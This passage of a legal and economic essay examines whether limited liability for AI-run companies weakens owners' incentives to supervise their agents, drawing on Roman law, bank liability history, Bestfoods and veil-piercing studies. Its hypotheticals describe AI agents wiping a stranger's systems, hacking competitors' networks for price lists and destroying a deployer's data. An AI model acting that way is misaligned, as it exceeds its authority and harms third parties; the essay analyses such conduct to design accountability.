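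An individual owner can reduce this risk somewhat by giving the agent less access, but only the developer can fix the model. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the fault by spending another $20 million a year on testing, which would prevent $50 million of expected harm. The owners together would save only $2.5 million a year, so they would not pay the developer to do it. If the developer had to pay for 5 percent of the harm the owners couldn't pay for, it would save about $2.4 million and would not do the testing either.

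Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them together and sells the bundle to investors. If too many borrowers default, senior investors lose money only after the junior investors' money has run out. In Zucca's comparison, the developer is like the bank, which decides how good the loans are, and victims are like the senior investors, because they bear the losses that remain after the companies' money runs out. But unlike real investors, who choose to buy and can demand a better price for a worse bundle, a factory owner cannot price the risk that a stranger's agent will wipe the factory's systems.

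Securitization rules require the seller to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca acknowledges that this rule has a different purpose, but uses it to show how far existing practice is from what AI would need. In his analysis, developers would take efficient care only if they bore nearly all of the loss that deployers couldn't pay. If nobody could observe their safety work, they would have to bear the full harm from their models' defects. The example of the parts dealers shows why a smaller share is not enough. The developer would buy the extra testing if it bore about 42 percent of the unpaid harm, but it would still reject other precautions worth less than about 2.5 times their cost.

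Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that no single firm could cover the damages from a sufficiently catastrophic event, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Like the parts dealer's owner, a developer would not bear the full loss from harm on that scale.

### Capital rules that ignore rare disasters

Regulators could respond by requiring companies to hold more capital, but the third problem Zucca identifies is that the usual way of setting such requirements gives little reward for preventing rare disasters that hit many companies together. Insurance regulators often require an insurer to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the coming year, which means failing no more than once in 200 years on average.

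Suppose a regulator applied this rule to all 1,000 parts dealers as a group, and the shared fault had a 0.4 percent chance of occurring each year. The dealers could satisfy the rule without holding any capital against the fault, because it would not occur in 99.6 percent of years. The fault would still cause $40 million a year in expected harm, but eliminating it would not reduce the dealers' capital requirement.

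If the chance were 1 percent, the rule would require capital for the full $10 billion, but it would require none for this loss once the chance fell below 0.5 percent. The rule therefore strongly rewards reducing the chance to just below 0.5 percent but doesn't reward reducing it further. This is tolerable in a rule designed to keep insurers solvent, but it is a bad way to encourage supervision. Delaware's draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital for an AIC, and the Secretary could easily borrow a standard of this kind from insurance.

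Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still be compatible with efficient care if lawmakers changed the rules on liability and capital, for example by counting companies under common control together.

### What the model leaves out

For the parts dealer's owner, monitoring costs $22,500 a year more than it saves in expected liability. Several things that Shavell's formula does not include could make up the difference, and the most reliable is probably the owner's wish for an agent that works. An unsupervised agent orders the wrong stock and annoys customers, and it can destroy its deployer's data, as happened at PocketOS. If monitoring prevents $22,500 a year of such losses, the owner will buy it.

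But the owner will then look for mistakes that cost the company money. An owner who checks sales figures every morning would soon see that an agent like Luna had ordered too many candles. The same owner might never notice that the parts dealer's agent was breaking into competitors' networks to get their price lists, because that misconduct would look like good performance until somebody traced it.

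Future profits also give an owner a reason to supervise. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which an insolvent firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the parts dealer expected to earn $150,000 a year indefinitely, that income would be worth $1.5 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. Added to the $500,000 in the bank, it would give the owner the $2 million at stake that makes monitoring worthwhile. In the model, fear of a ruinous lawsuit can even make a firm more careful than it should be.

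The threat of losing future profits gives an owner less reason to take care if the owner can restart the same agent in a new company, since most of those profits would survive the bankruptcy. The effect reverses when a firm is more likely to fail from lack of profits than from a lawsuit, because spending on care then brings bankruptcy closer. Such a firm takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts. Many small businesses that rely on AI agents to keep costs down may be in this position.

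A bad reputation can cost an owner more than a lawsuit, but mainly when the victims are customers. Trout finds that market pressure partly substitutes for liability in that case, because buyers avoid products they believe are unsafe. If the agent attacks the network of someone who isn't a customer, that person has no business to withdraw from the owner.

Regulators can also require monitoring, regardless of how much the owner stands to lose. Shavell thought this was useful but saw two limits. First, regulators have to know which precautions to require. Second, a firm that takes them still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so people will run too many risky agents even if they run each one properly. He thought the threat of prison could influence people with no assets, though imprisoning them is costly for society. That threat would be hard to use against an owner who merely failed to watch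 an agent.

Some factors missing from the model weaken an owner's reasons to supervise. Trout notes that people tend to buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters, and that the AI industry has many optimistic founders. An owner with $2 million at stake who mistakes a 2 percent chance of disaster for 0.2 percent will see no reason to spend $30,000 on preventing it.

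## What happened when liability was limited in the past?

Shavell's formula alone cannot show how much care owners actually take when they can lose only a little. Company history provides some evidence, because lawmakers have limited owners' liability to very different degrees at different times. One of the oldest examples involves businesses run by people who, like AI agents today, were not legal persons.

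### The Roman peculium

A Roman slave could run a business using a *peculium*, a fund that the master owned and could take back. The slave could trade with it without asking permission for each deal. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master, but could normally collect no more than the amount in the peculium plus any benefit the master had received from the deal.

The cap protected only a master who kept out of the business. The jurist Gaius, who wrote an introduction to Roman law in the second century, describes several lawsuits that a creditor could bring, depending on what the master had done:

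| What the master had done | What the creditor could claim |
| --- | --- |
| Let the slave have a peculium | Up to the value of the peculium, after the master had deducted whatever the slave owed him |
| Knew that the slave was trading with it | A proportional share of the trading fund, with the master no longer ahead of other creditors |
| Ordered the deal | The whole debt |
| Put the slave in charge of a shop or ship | The whole of any debt from running it |

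A master who knew about the trading could therefore lose more than one who didn't. Token holders who voted in the Ooki DAO were in a similar position.

An AI agent's wallet works much like a peculium in practice. The deployer puts money in, the agent spends it without needing approval, and the deployer can take back what is left. But the wallet limits only what the agent can spend, not what the deployer may owe if the agent does damage. An LLC limits that liability too, as would the "digital peculium" some scholars have proposed.

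Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, fits the last row of the table better than the first. Under the Roman rule, anyone who appointed a manager for a shop was liable for all the debts the manager agreed to in running it. An LLC limits the liability of an owner who appoints a manager, a protection that Roman law reserved for masters who took no part in the business.

The peculium capped a master's liability only for debts from deals. If a slave stole something or damaged a stranger's property, the master had to pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim. Gaius explains that it would be unjust for a slave's wrongdoing to make the master lose more than the slave himself. A master who knew about the wrong and could have prevented it could not hand over the slave instead of paying in full. Masters therefore had a strong reason to stop wrongdoing they knew about, but much less reason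 to look for it. Handing over an AI agent would be worth very little to a victim, because the owner could keep a copy.

The Roman system also depended on slaves' fears and hopes. A master could have a slave beaten, and many slaves saved money in the peculium to buy their freedom. An AI agent has no clear counterpart to either, so the Roman example is weak support for letting an agent manage a fund without oversight.

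### How limited liability became normal

In England before 1844, manufacturers had difficulty getting a corporate charter. Large firms usually organized as unincorporated joint stock companies, and each shareholder was liable for all of the firm's debts. This did not scare investors away. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, report that England had almost 1,000 such companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. (Torts are wrongs, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue without having a contract.)

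Parliament let these companies incorporate in 1844 but kept their shareholders liable until 1855. After that, most companies could limit their owners' liability if they registered and put the word "Limited" at the end of their names. The word was a warning to potential lenders. It didn't help people who never dealt with the company, and neither would the "Automatizada" label in Argentina's bill.

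In the 1890s the law still assumed that a company was a group of people, and it required at least seven shareholders. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, met this requirement by giving one share each to his wife and five of his children and keeping the other 20,001. He sold his business to the company, which owed him part of the price as a secured loan, to be repaid before its ordinary debts. When the company failed, its ordinary creditors got nothing and tried to make Salomon pay. Two lower courts sided with them, but in November 1896 the House of Lords ruled in *Salomon v Salomon* that the company was a separate person and its debts were not his.

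Lord Macnaghten said that the creditors had only themselves to blame, since they knew they were dealing with a company. This is reasonable for a leather supplier who could have asked for cash, but not for a factory owner whose systems a stranger's AI agent has wiped. The ruling applies to both, and it made the one-owner company secure long before legislatures formally allowed such companies.

Some states kept owners liable for longer. Massachusetts waited until 1830 to adopt limited liability and Rhode Island until 1849, and according to Hansmann and Kraakman, neither fell noticeably behind its neighbors in industry. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 1 percent of the shares was liable for 1 percent of the company's debts. The rule also applied to shareholders of companies formed elsewhere.

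California's growth during those years is good evidence that an economy can develop without limited liability, but not that California companies were more careful. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that nobody had collected the data needed to find out whether they were, and that accidents big enough to bankrupt a large company were probably rare at the time.

Unlimited liability also does not guarantee that owners will notice problems. British bank shareholders had unlimited liability for much of the nineteenth century, according to a Cato Institute brief on bankers' liability. One of their banks, the City of Glasgow Bank, collapsed in 1878 after its directors had hidden its losses for years. Paying the bank's debts ruined most of its shareholders, and the directors went to prison. The shareholders had a strong financial reason to uncover the fraud, but they couldn't see the real accounts.

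### Banks whose shareholders could lose twice

American banks provide better evidence about care because liability rules differed between banks for decades. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and have to pay up to $100 more if the bank failed. Congress imposed this rule on all national banks in 1863. By 1930, 34 states also imposed it on the banks they regulated, while the other states had ordinary limited liability, which economists call single liability in this context.

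*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, 2021) describes a study by Aldunate and three co-authors of state-regulated banks in the Great Depression. They compared nearby banks of similar size on opposite sides of a state border. Single-liability banks were 29 percent more likely to get into distress, defined as closing temporarily or permanently, selling out to another bank, or having to raise new capital. They were 69 percent more likely to sell out and 20 percent more likely to close permanently. National banks had double liability everywhere, so the researchers used them to check that the difference did not simply reflect worse economic conditions in the single-liability states.

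Another advantage of the design is that shareholders made the extra payment only after a bank had failed, so the money could not have kept the bank alive. The difference must come from how people behaved, but it is not clear whose behavior mattered. Just before the Depression, the single-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the others. They may have made riskier loans, or gambled once they started losing money. Their depositors may also have panicked sooner because they had less protection, in which case the shareholders need not have been any less careful.

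*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) found support for this last explanation. It compared state banks in New York, which had double liability, with state banks in New Jersey, which had single liability, using the national banks in each state as a baseline. The sample included only members of the Federal Reserve System. From 1925 to mid-1929, double-liability banks did not hold significantly more cash or capital. During the Depression, however, single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months.

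Anderson and colleagues think double liability had two opposing effects. Shareholders had more to lose from a risky loan, but depositors felt safer and monitored the bank less. For AI agents, the second effect should be small when the victims are strangers. A factory owner who has never heard of the AI-run parts dealer isn't monitoring it, so making the dealer's owner liable can't reduce that monitoring. But the dealer's lenders and suppliers might monitor it less.

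Other studies also disagree about whether shareholder liability made banks more cautious. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "skin in the game" reduce risk taking?*, found that banks borrowed less, relative to their owners' money, in states where owners were liable for losses. However, *Double Liability at Early American Banks* found that banks borrowed more after a rule change increased shareholders' liability. Lenders may have been willing to lend more because shareholders could be held liable for the debt.

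The study closest to the case of a single owner is about bankers' marriages. In New England in the 1860s and 1870s, a banker's creditors could take property his wife had brought to the marriage, unless the couple had married after a reform protecting it. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared banks whose managers had married before and after these reforms. Anderson and colleagues summarize the study as finding that banks took less risk when their managers had more to lose.

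Aldunate suspects that double liability worked the same way, because bank managers in the 1920s usually owned a lot of their bank's stock. If that is right, liability made banks safer mainly because the people who approved the loans could lose their own money. An AI manager owns no stock, so liability can improve its decisions only through the company's human owner. It can't do so if the owner pays no attention to those decisions, although the risk of being held liable is also a reason to start paying attention.

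### Moving dangerous work into small companies

Some workers who handle dangerous substances fall ill only decades later. By then, a company that did only the dangerous work may have paid out its profits and closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large firms had an incentive to hand dangerous work to such companies. They tested this with data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980. Hansmann and Kraakman report that small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the overall trend would suggest. Ringleb and Wiggins link this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

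Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were independent. Large firms may also have had other reasons for buying from small suppliers, such as cheaper labor. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore go too far when they cite the study as showing that a very large proportion of these firms entered mainly to avoid liability. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, a later study of workplace exposure by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that when large firms faced this kind of liability, they were less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves, and small firms produced more.

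*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states as they introduced strict liability for toxic pollution and found that it made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, though the effect depended on the size of the firm. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow.

The most detailed evidence comes from a court decision. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up a toxic site that its insolvent subsidiary had left behind. Federal appeals courts in about half the country had already applied the narrower rule, so the decision changed little there. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two halves from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with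 an average of 2.8 plants each. Where parents gained protection,

- plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years, relative to the other plants,
- they made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, and
- they did not detectably increase production or employment.

Shavell's model predicts this pattern. Subsidiaries polluted more because they spent less on preventing pollution, not because they produced more, and the change was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts. It probably weakened some of them further financially, since the share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent.

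The decision should not have affected plants with no parent company, and their pollution did not increase. This makes a regional boom or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. The exact percentages are less certain. Companies report their own emissions, and nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution, which makes percentage changes sensitive to how researchers treat the zeros. Akey and Appel tried an alternative treatment and got similar results. The legal rule also varied among only eleven court regions, which makes coincidence harder to rule out, although dropping any one region did not change the conclusion.

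The study also offers evidence on whether a stronger liability shield encourages owners to supervise. Before *Bestfoods*, courts in four of the eleven regions could hold a parent liable for getting involved in its subsidiary's daily operations, so parents there had a reason not to get involved. After the decision, a parent could safely monitor a subsidiary's performance, approve its budgets and set general policies. Yet pollution in those four regions rose, by roughly as much as in the other regions that the decision affected. It should have fallen if fear of liability had been the main thing holding back good supervision.

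Delaware's draft would similarly give the owner of an AIC less personal liability and more freedom to get involved. *Bestfoods* suggests that owners may use that freedom less than the draft's supporters hope. The comparison isn't perfect, because a parent company could already choose its subsidiary's directors and probably had less to gain from the new freedom than the owner of an AIC would.

The American hazardous waste industry moved in the opposite direction. In the 1970s it was mostly small firms with very little capital. A 1976 law required them to have minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability for toxic sites to owners and operators, which courts sometimes took to include parent companies, lenders and customers. By 1991, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, fewer and larger firms with substantial capital dominated the industry. But liability wasn't the only cause,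 because the rules also forced firms to buy expensive equipment, which favors large firms.

### One company for every two taxis

Taxi owners in New York split their businesses into many companies to protect their assets, which Arbel and colleagues doubt businesses would do. In 1962 a cab ran down and severely injured a man named Walkovszky. The cab belonged to a company with two cabs. Its shareholder, Carlton, allegedly had ten such companies, each with the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000 per cab. Walkovszky said that the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs and garage and were really one business.

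In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally on these facts. The majority reasoned that if $10,000 was too little insurance, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Keating dissented because he thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies too poor to pay for accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to have. The court let Walkovszky amend his allegations against Carlton, and a later version survived.

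Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, defend the general approach. They argue that if courts made the owner of a divided fleet pay for every accident, someone who owned just one cab would still have limited liability, and therefore lower costs. Fleets would lose business to single-cab owners, who tend to carry less insurance, and victims would be no better off. This is a good objection to singling out divided fleets, but it doesn't apply to a rule that makes all cab owners liable for the injuries their cabs cause.

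Shipowners commonly put each vessel in its own company, often one registered in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. Leibo and colleagues see the seizure of ships as a model for ownerless AI agents, but a victim can't seize a ship that has sunk and may then look for another ship with the same owner to seize. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, Britain pressured its Liberian owner by having another of the company's tankers seized in Singapore. The owner eventually settled with Britain and France for £3 million. If a different company had owned each tanker, Britain could not have relied on common ownership to seize the second one.

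South Africa has closed this gap by letting claimants seize an "associated" ship owned by a different company under the same control. The rule resembles Zucca's idea of counting AI companies under common control together, and it shows that courts can apply such a rule when there is an asset to seize.

A ship or a New York cab is worth something, but an AI agent that resells parts needs only an account with a model's developer and some cash. Its owner can set up another company in minutes. The owner of twenty agents can therefore divide the business more cheaply than Carlton could, and each company may have less money to pay its victims.

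### Should owners pay for harm to strangers?

Easterbrook and Fischel think limited liability is most useful in large companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Investors can put a little money into many companies because no single failure can ruin them. They don't need to investigate how rich the other shareholders are, as they would if they had to cover what a poor shareholder couldn't pay. Shares sell at one price regardless of the buyer's wealth, which makes it easier to buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Managers can also attempt risky but worthwhile projects without endangering anyone's savings.

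None of these advantages applies to a company with a single owner and no traded shares. Easterbrook and Fischel accept most of this. They write that in companies with few shareholders, the people who supply the money usually also make the decisions, so limited liability doesn't save them the cost of monitoring managers. They also think it gives these owners a much stronger incentive to take excessive risks. An AI manager restores some of the separation between owning a company and running it, but with only one owner, there is no duplicated monitoring for limited liability to prevent.

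They argue that insurance helps protect strangers whom a company might harm. They agree that a lender can charge more interest for the risk of not being repaid, whereas an accident victim gets nothing in advance. But they argue that a company will often buy more insurance than its capital would justify, because its managers don't want to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. The insurer then charges more if the company takes more risks. They admit that this works less well in subsidiaries, whose managers can often return to the parent company.

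In a company run by an AI agent, this mechanism almost disappears, because the manager has no job to lose. The owner would have to want the insurance.

Hansmann and Kraakman would abolish limited liability for torts but keep it for contracts, because a bank can check a company's assets before lending, while a pedestrian can't check a taxi company's accounts before crossing the street. Each shareholder would pay a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to their holding, so the sole owner of an LLC would pay all of them. Some small businesses would close because they could not get enough insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as an advantage, since a business that is profitable only because its victims absorb part of the cost may be doing more harm than good.

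Figures that Hansmann and Kraakman got from the insurer Aetna in 1990 suggest that a limited company can usually pay for ordinary accidents. Aetna had about 350,000 policies with ordinary businesses, most with limits between $300,000 and $1 million per accident, and estimated that only about 100 claims a year used up the full coverage. But that number may understate how often harm exceeded coverage, because a victim who knows there is nothing beyond the policy has a reason to settle for less. The figures also don't show how often an AI agent would cause harm that exceeds any normal policy.

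The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest accepted the proposal's aim for the sake of argument but thought financial markets would make the proposal ineffective, because shares would end up with investors in countries whose courts would not collect the money. This problem is serious for a company with thousands of shareholders but less so for an AI-run company with one owner in Ohio, though that owner could sell the company to a foreign nominee.

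In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026), who warned about algorithmic entities in 2018, proposes a federal law that would make the people who ultimately control a company liable for its torts, even if they own no shares. Those who didn't pay could no longer do business in the United States. A victim could usually collect in one lawsuit instead of thousands.

LoPucki's proposal would base liability on actual control rather than the ability to control. An owner who left every decision to an AI agent might therefore argue that they could have controlled the company but never did. If courts accepted that argument, the owners who supervise least would avoid liability. The drafters could prevent this by counting the decision to put an agent in charge as an exercise of control.

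*Incorporating Responsibility* proposes keeping investors protected from liability and making the state that incorporates a business liable to the business's victims. Under that rule, Delaware would have a strong reason to check how an AIC's owner supervises its agent, since an unpaid judgment could cost the state far more than the $1,000 annual fee.

In 1985 Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that the data needed to weigh the costs of limited liability against its benefits did not exist. Akey and Appel have since supplied some of that data, which supports Hansmann and Kraakman's view that limited liability makes companies less careful. Nobody has comparable data on how much useful business would disappear if owners were liable. That loss would probably be smaller for a one-owner company that rents an AI agent than for a Victorian railway, which needed money from thousands of strangers.

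### The humans inside past companies

In all these cases limited liability protected the owners, but the people doing the work could still be sued or prosecuted. Walkovszky sued the driver as well as Carlton. The tanker *Prestige*, which sank off Spain in 2002, belonged to a Liberian company. Spanish authorities jailed its captain for 83 days, and he was later convicted of causing environmental damage through recklessness.

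The historical studies therefore measure what happened when owners had less to lose but workers and managers remained exposed and so still had their own reasons to obey the law. Pollution at these companies rose by 5 to 9 percent. If an AI agent had been running the plants, nobody inside them would have had those reasons, and the increase might have been larger. The court decision also left other environmental regulation in place, whereas AI agents do many kinds of work that no regulator inspects.

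Human managers can also worsen the effects of limited liability. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives stood to gain from big swings in the share price. An AI agent has no stock options, so it may follow an owner's instruction to put safety ahead of profit more reliably than such an executive would follow the same instruction from a board. But an owner with little to lose has less reason to give that instruction, or to check whether the agent follows it.

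## Who can still be sued when the company cannot pay?

Suppose the AI-run parts dealer has paid its $500,000 and still owes the factory owner $9.5 million for the systems its agent wiped. Limited liability blocks only the argument that the dealer's owner must pay because they own the company. The factory owner could still argue that the dealer's owner was negligent, that the company was never really separate from its owner, or that money left the company when it should have stayed there for creditors. The factory owner could also try to sue the developer of the agent's model, which is usually much richer than the dealer's owner.

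### The owner's own negligence

A negligence claim against the dealer's owner would probably depend on whether the owner owed the factory a duty of care and whether more care would have prevented the damage.

Courts readily find a duty when someone's own actions create a danger, but are more reluctant when someone fails to prevent one. An owner who picked the model, wrote its instructions and gave it passwords has clearly acted. An investor who bought an LLC with an agent already in charge and never intervened would be harder to sue. That investor's lawyer would argue that shareholders have no duty to strangers to supervise a company's staff, and that the same rule applies to an AI agent.

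Whether a failure to monitor the agent caused the harm depends heavily on how fast the agent worked. If it spent two days breaking into the factory's network, a dealer who read the log every evening would probably have caught it. If the break-in took four minutes, reading the log would not have helped, and the factory owner would have to base the claim on the dealer's earlier choices, such as letting an agent that compares prices run commands on other people's servers. Negligence law may therefore do more to encourage careful configuration of agents than to encourage monitoring.

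Even a negligent owner might not have to pay the whole $9.5 million. American courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers whose only loss is financial, and they have disagreed about whether wiped data counts as damaged property. In many states, each defendant also pays only for its own share of the fault, and the law treats the owner and the company as separate defendants even though the company consists of the owner's money and some software. If a jury put 70 percent of the blame on the company and 30 percent on its owner, the owner would owe $3 million.

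If the owner was careful, there is no negligence claim against them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The owner would not be vicariously liable either, because the agent works for the company, not for its owner. Even a vicarious liability claim against the company has a problem, which the Institute for Law & AI describes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and it is hard to see how software can commit one if it has no legal duties. Giving agents legal duties might solve that problem, but it would not make the owner personally liable.

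### How often do courts pierce the veil?

To pierce the veil, a plaintiff generally has to show that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Typical evidence is that the owner paid personal bills from the company's account, drained its money, or put in far too little at the start. Delaware's courts are especially reluctant to pierce. Courts elsewhere often apply the law of the state where the company was formed, so an owner can get Delaware's rule by forming the company there.

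A 1991 study by the law professor Robert Thompson examined 1,600 reported decisions through 1985 on whether to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding a company's owners liable for its debts. Courts did so in 40 percent of them, and in 45 percent of those from California, according to FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*. The rate has been lower since then, but *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) combined later studies with new data and found no significant downward trend.

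In theory, the sole owner of an AI-run company seems vulnerable to veil piercing, in which a court holds shareholders liable for the company's debts. Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about half the cases against companies with a single shareholder, and never in a case against a company with publicly traded shares. Plaintiffs also do much better against companies with few employees, and undercapitalization is strongly associated with success.

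The 40 percent figure doesn't measure a victim's chance of winning, because Thompson could count only disputes that ended in a reported decision, and people with hopeless claims mostly don't bring them. Tort victims need the most help, because they can't protect themselves in advance as a lender can. Yet in Thompson's sample, courts pierced the corporate veil in about 42 percent of contract cases but only 31 percent of tort cases. In a later count of 2,908 decisions, the rate was higher in tort cases, so it is unclear whether tort victims are at a disadvantage.

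A bigger problem for the factory owner is that successful piercing claims usually involve evidence of misconduct by the company's owner. *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?* studied more than 300 decisions that upheld such claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the company's owner had deceived creditors or improperly removed its assets. An honest owner who ignores an agent has done neither, so the factory owner would have to argue that $500,000 was too little capital for an agent with internet access, and hope that the court would pierce the veil on that ground alone.

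Veil piercing gives owners good reason to keep clean accounts but very little reason to supervise an agent. Someone with 20 LLCs, each with its own bank account and tidy books, may be safer from personal liability than an owner who supervises an agent carefully but once paid a personal dental bill from the company's account.

### China's rule for one-person companies

Under Article 23 of the Chinese company law in force since July 2024, a company's sole shareholder is jointly liable for its debts unless they can prove that the company's property is separate from their own. In the United States, a plaintiff would have to prove that the owner had mixed the two.

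Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University, considers how this rule applies to companies that one person runs with the help of AI, which Chinese local governments have been promoting. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), Liu would by default attribute what the AI does to the company that deploys it and benefits from it. The AI is not a director or shareholder and bears no liability of its own. Liu wants courts to first identify the type of business from its registration, where the money went and who controlled the algorithm, and only then apply the liability rule for that type. Founders who call a sole proprietorship a "one-person company" would still owe all its debts.

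Many careless founders would be liable under the Chinese rule, but the owner of an AI-run company might find it unusually easy to satisfy, because software is good at keeping separate accounts. The parts dealer's owner could show a Chinese court perfect books and owe nothing more, without ever having looked at what the agent was doing.

Liu also wants duties of care and recordkeeping that match how autonomous the AI is, human confirmation of important decisions, audits of the algorithm, and a way for humans to take over in an emergency. These would do more for oversight than separate accounts. A legislature could go further and make limited liability depend on them, so that a sole owner had to prove that they had supervised the AI as well as kept separate accounts.

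### Money that has left the company

A victim can sometimes recover money that the owner took out of the company. Under American fraudulent transfer laws, creditors can undo a payment that the company made to cheat them. They can also undo a payment that left the company with unreasonably few assets for its business, if the company got nothing of similar value in return. The usual deadline is four years. LLC laws also forbid payments to owners that would make the company insolvent.

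If the dealer's owner moved the $500,000 to a personal account the day after the break-in, the factory owner would probably get it back. Ordinary profits are much harder to recover. Suppose the dealer's owner had withdrawn $300,000 a year for three years, while the company paid its bills and kept $500,000 in the bank. The factory owner would have to prove that $500,000 was unreasonably little, which is the same argument as in a piercing case. Even if the claim fully succeeded, it would recover only $900,000, because these laws return only what left the company.

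They would not help against an owner who closed the company and restarted the agent in a new one, if little money changed hands. But a court may hold the new company liable for the old one's debts if it is a "mere continuation" of the same business. A new company that runs the same agent with the same owner, suppliers and customers would be a strong candidate. The victim still has to find the new company, which may have no more money than the old one.

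### Can the owner go to prison?

Prosecutors can charge owners personally, but they usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. The main federal hacking offenses require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and the dealer's owner did not know about the break-in. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so an owner who found a competitor's confidential price list in the agent's files and then switched off the alerts would risk conviction, while one who never set up any alerts probably would not.

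In a few areas of law, ignorance is not a defense. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem but did not. He was fined $250. Courts apply this doctrine mainly to food, drugs and other matters of public health and safety, and Congress would probably have to extend it to AI agents. The doctrine would suit a company with no human employees, since the owner may be the only person with authority over the agent.

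Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Senators who support such liability argue that it would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill's effect on wrappers would depend largely on who counts as the operator. If only the LLC did, prosecutors could convict a company that can't be imprisoned and may already have no money.

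### Does watching the agent make an owner easier to sue?

Under *Bestfoods*, the 1998 decision after which some factories polluted more, a parent company can monitor its subsidiary without becoming liable for the subsidiary's pollution. But the parent is liable for its own actions if it managed or directed the operations that caused the pollution.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but courts have used similar reasoning in other areas of law. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire sued the refinery's parent company, alleging that its budget cuts had made the refinery unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it directed how the subsidiary carried out the parent's strategy, disregarded the subsidiary's interests in doing so, and could foresee the injury. Setting a tight budget was not enough by itself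 to make a parent liable.

Under this approach, the parts dealer's owner could safely read monthly reports. But if the owner noticed that the agent was struggling to get price lists and told it to be more persistent, they would have directed the activity that went wrong, and it seems right that they should be easier to sue.

Perversely, an owner who tries to make the agent safer but does it badly may be easier to sue than one who does nothing. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), an English court held a parent company liable to a man who had developed asbestosis while working for its subsidiary. The court relied partly on the parent's superior knowledge of the risks and its involvement in health and safety, which included employing a medical adviser for the whole group. A parent that had taken no interest in the workers' health would have been harder to sue. Under a related American rule, someone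 who takes on a safety task for another can be liable to third parties for doing it carelessly, for example if other people relied on it. An owner who took over checking the agent's log and then skipped a week might be worse off than one who had never opened it.

Corporate owners are less exposed to this than human owners are. Under *Bestfoods*, courts presume that people who hold positions in both a parent and its subsidiary are acting for the subsidiary when they run its business. A holding company could therefore make one of its employees an officer of the subsidiary and have them supervise the agent there. If the employee supervised it badly, the holding company would have a good defense. A human owner could not avoid liability this way, because people are liable for their own negligence even when working for a company.

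This problem is probably smaller for AI agents than for factories. Most people who own an AI-run company will have chosen and configured the agent themselves, which is enough involvement for a negligence claim. Staying uninvolved mainly protects owners who bought a finished company or paid someone else to set it up.

A duty to supervise could reverse the perverse effect, because never opening the log would then be negligent too. It could do so even if owners who supervised still faced some risk of personal liability. Monitoring was worthwhile for the parts dealer's owner if not monitoring carried at least a 12 percent chance of personal liability after a disaster, assuming that monitoring removed this risk. If an owner who monitored still had a 20 percent chance, that threshold would rise only to about 17 percent, because monitoring also makes a disaster less likely.

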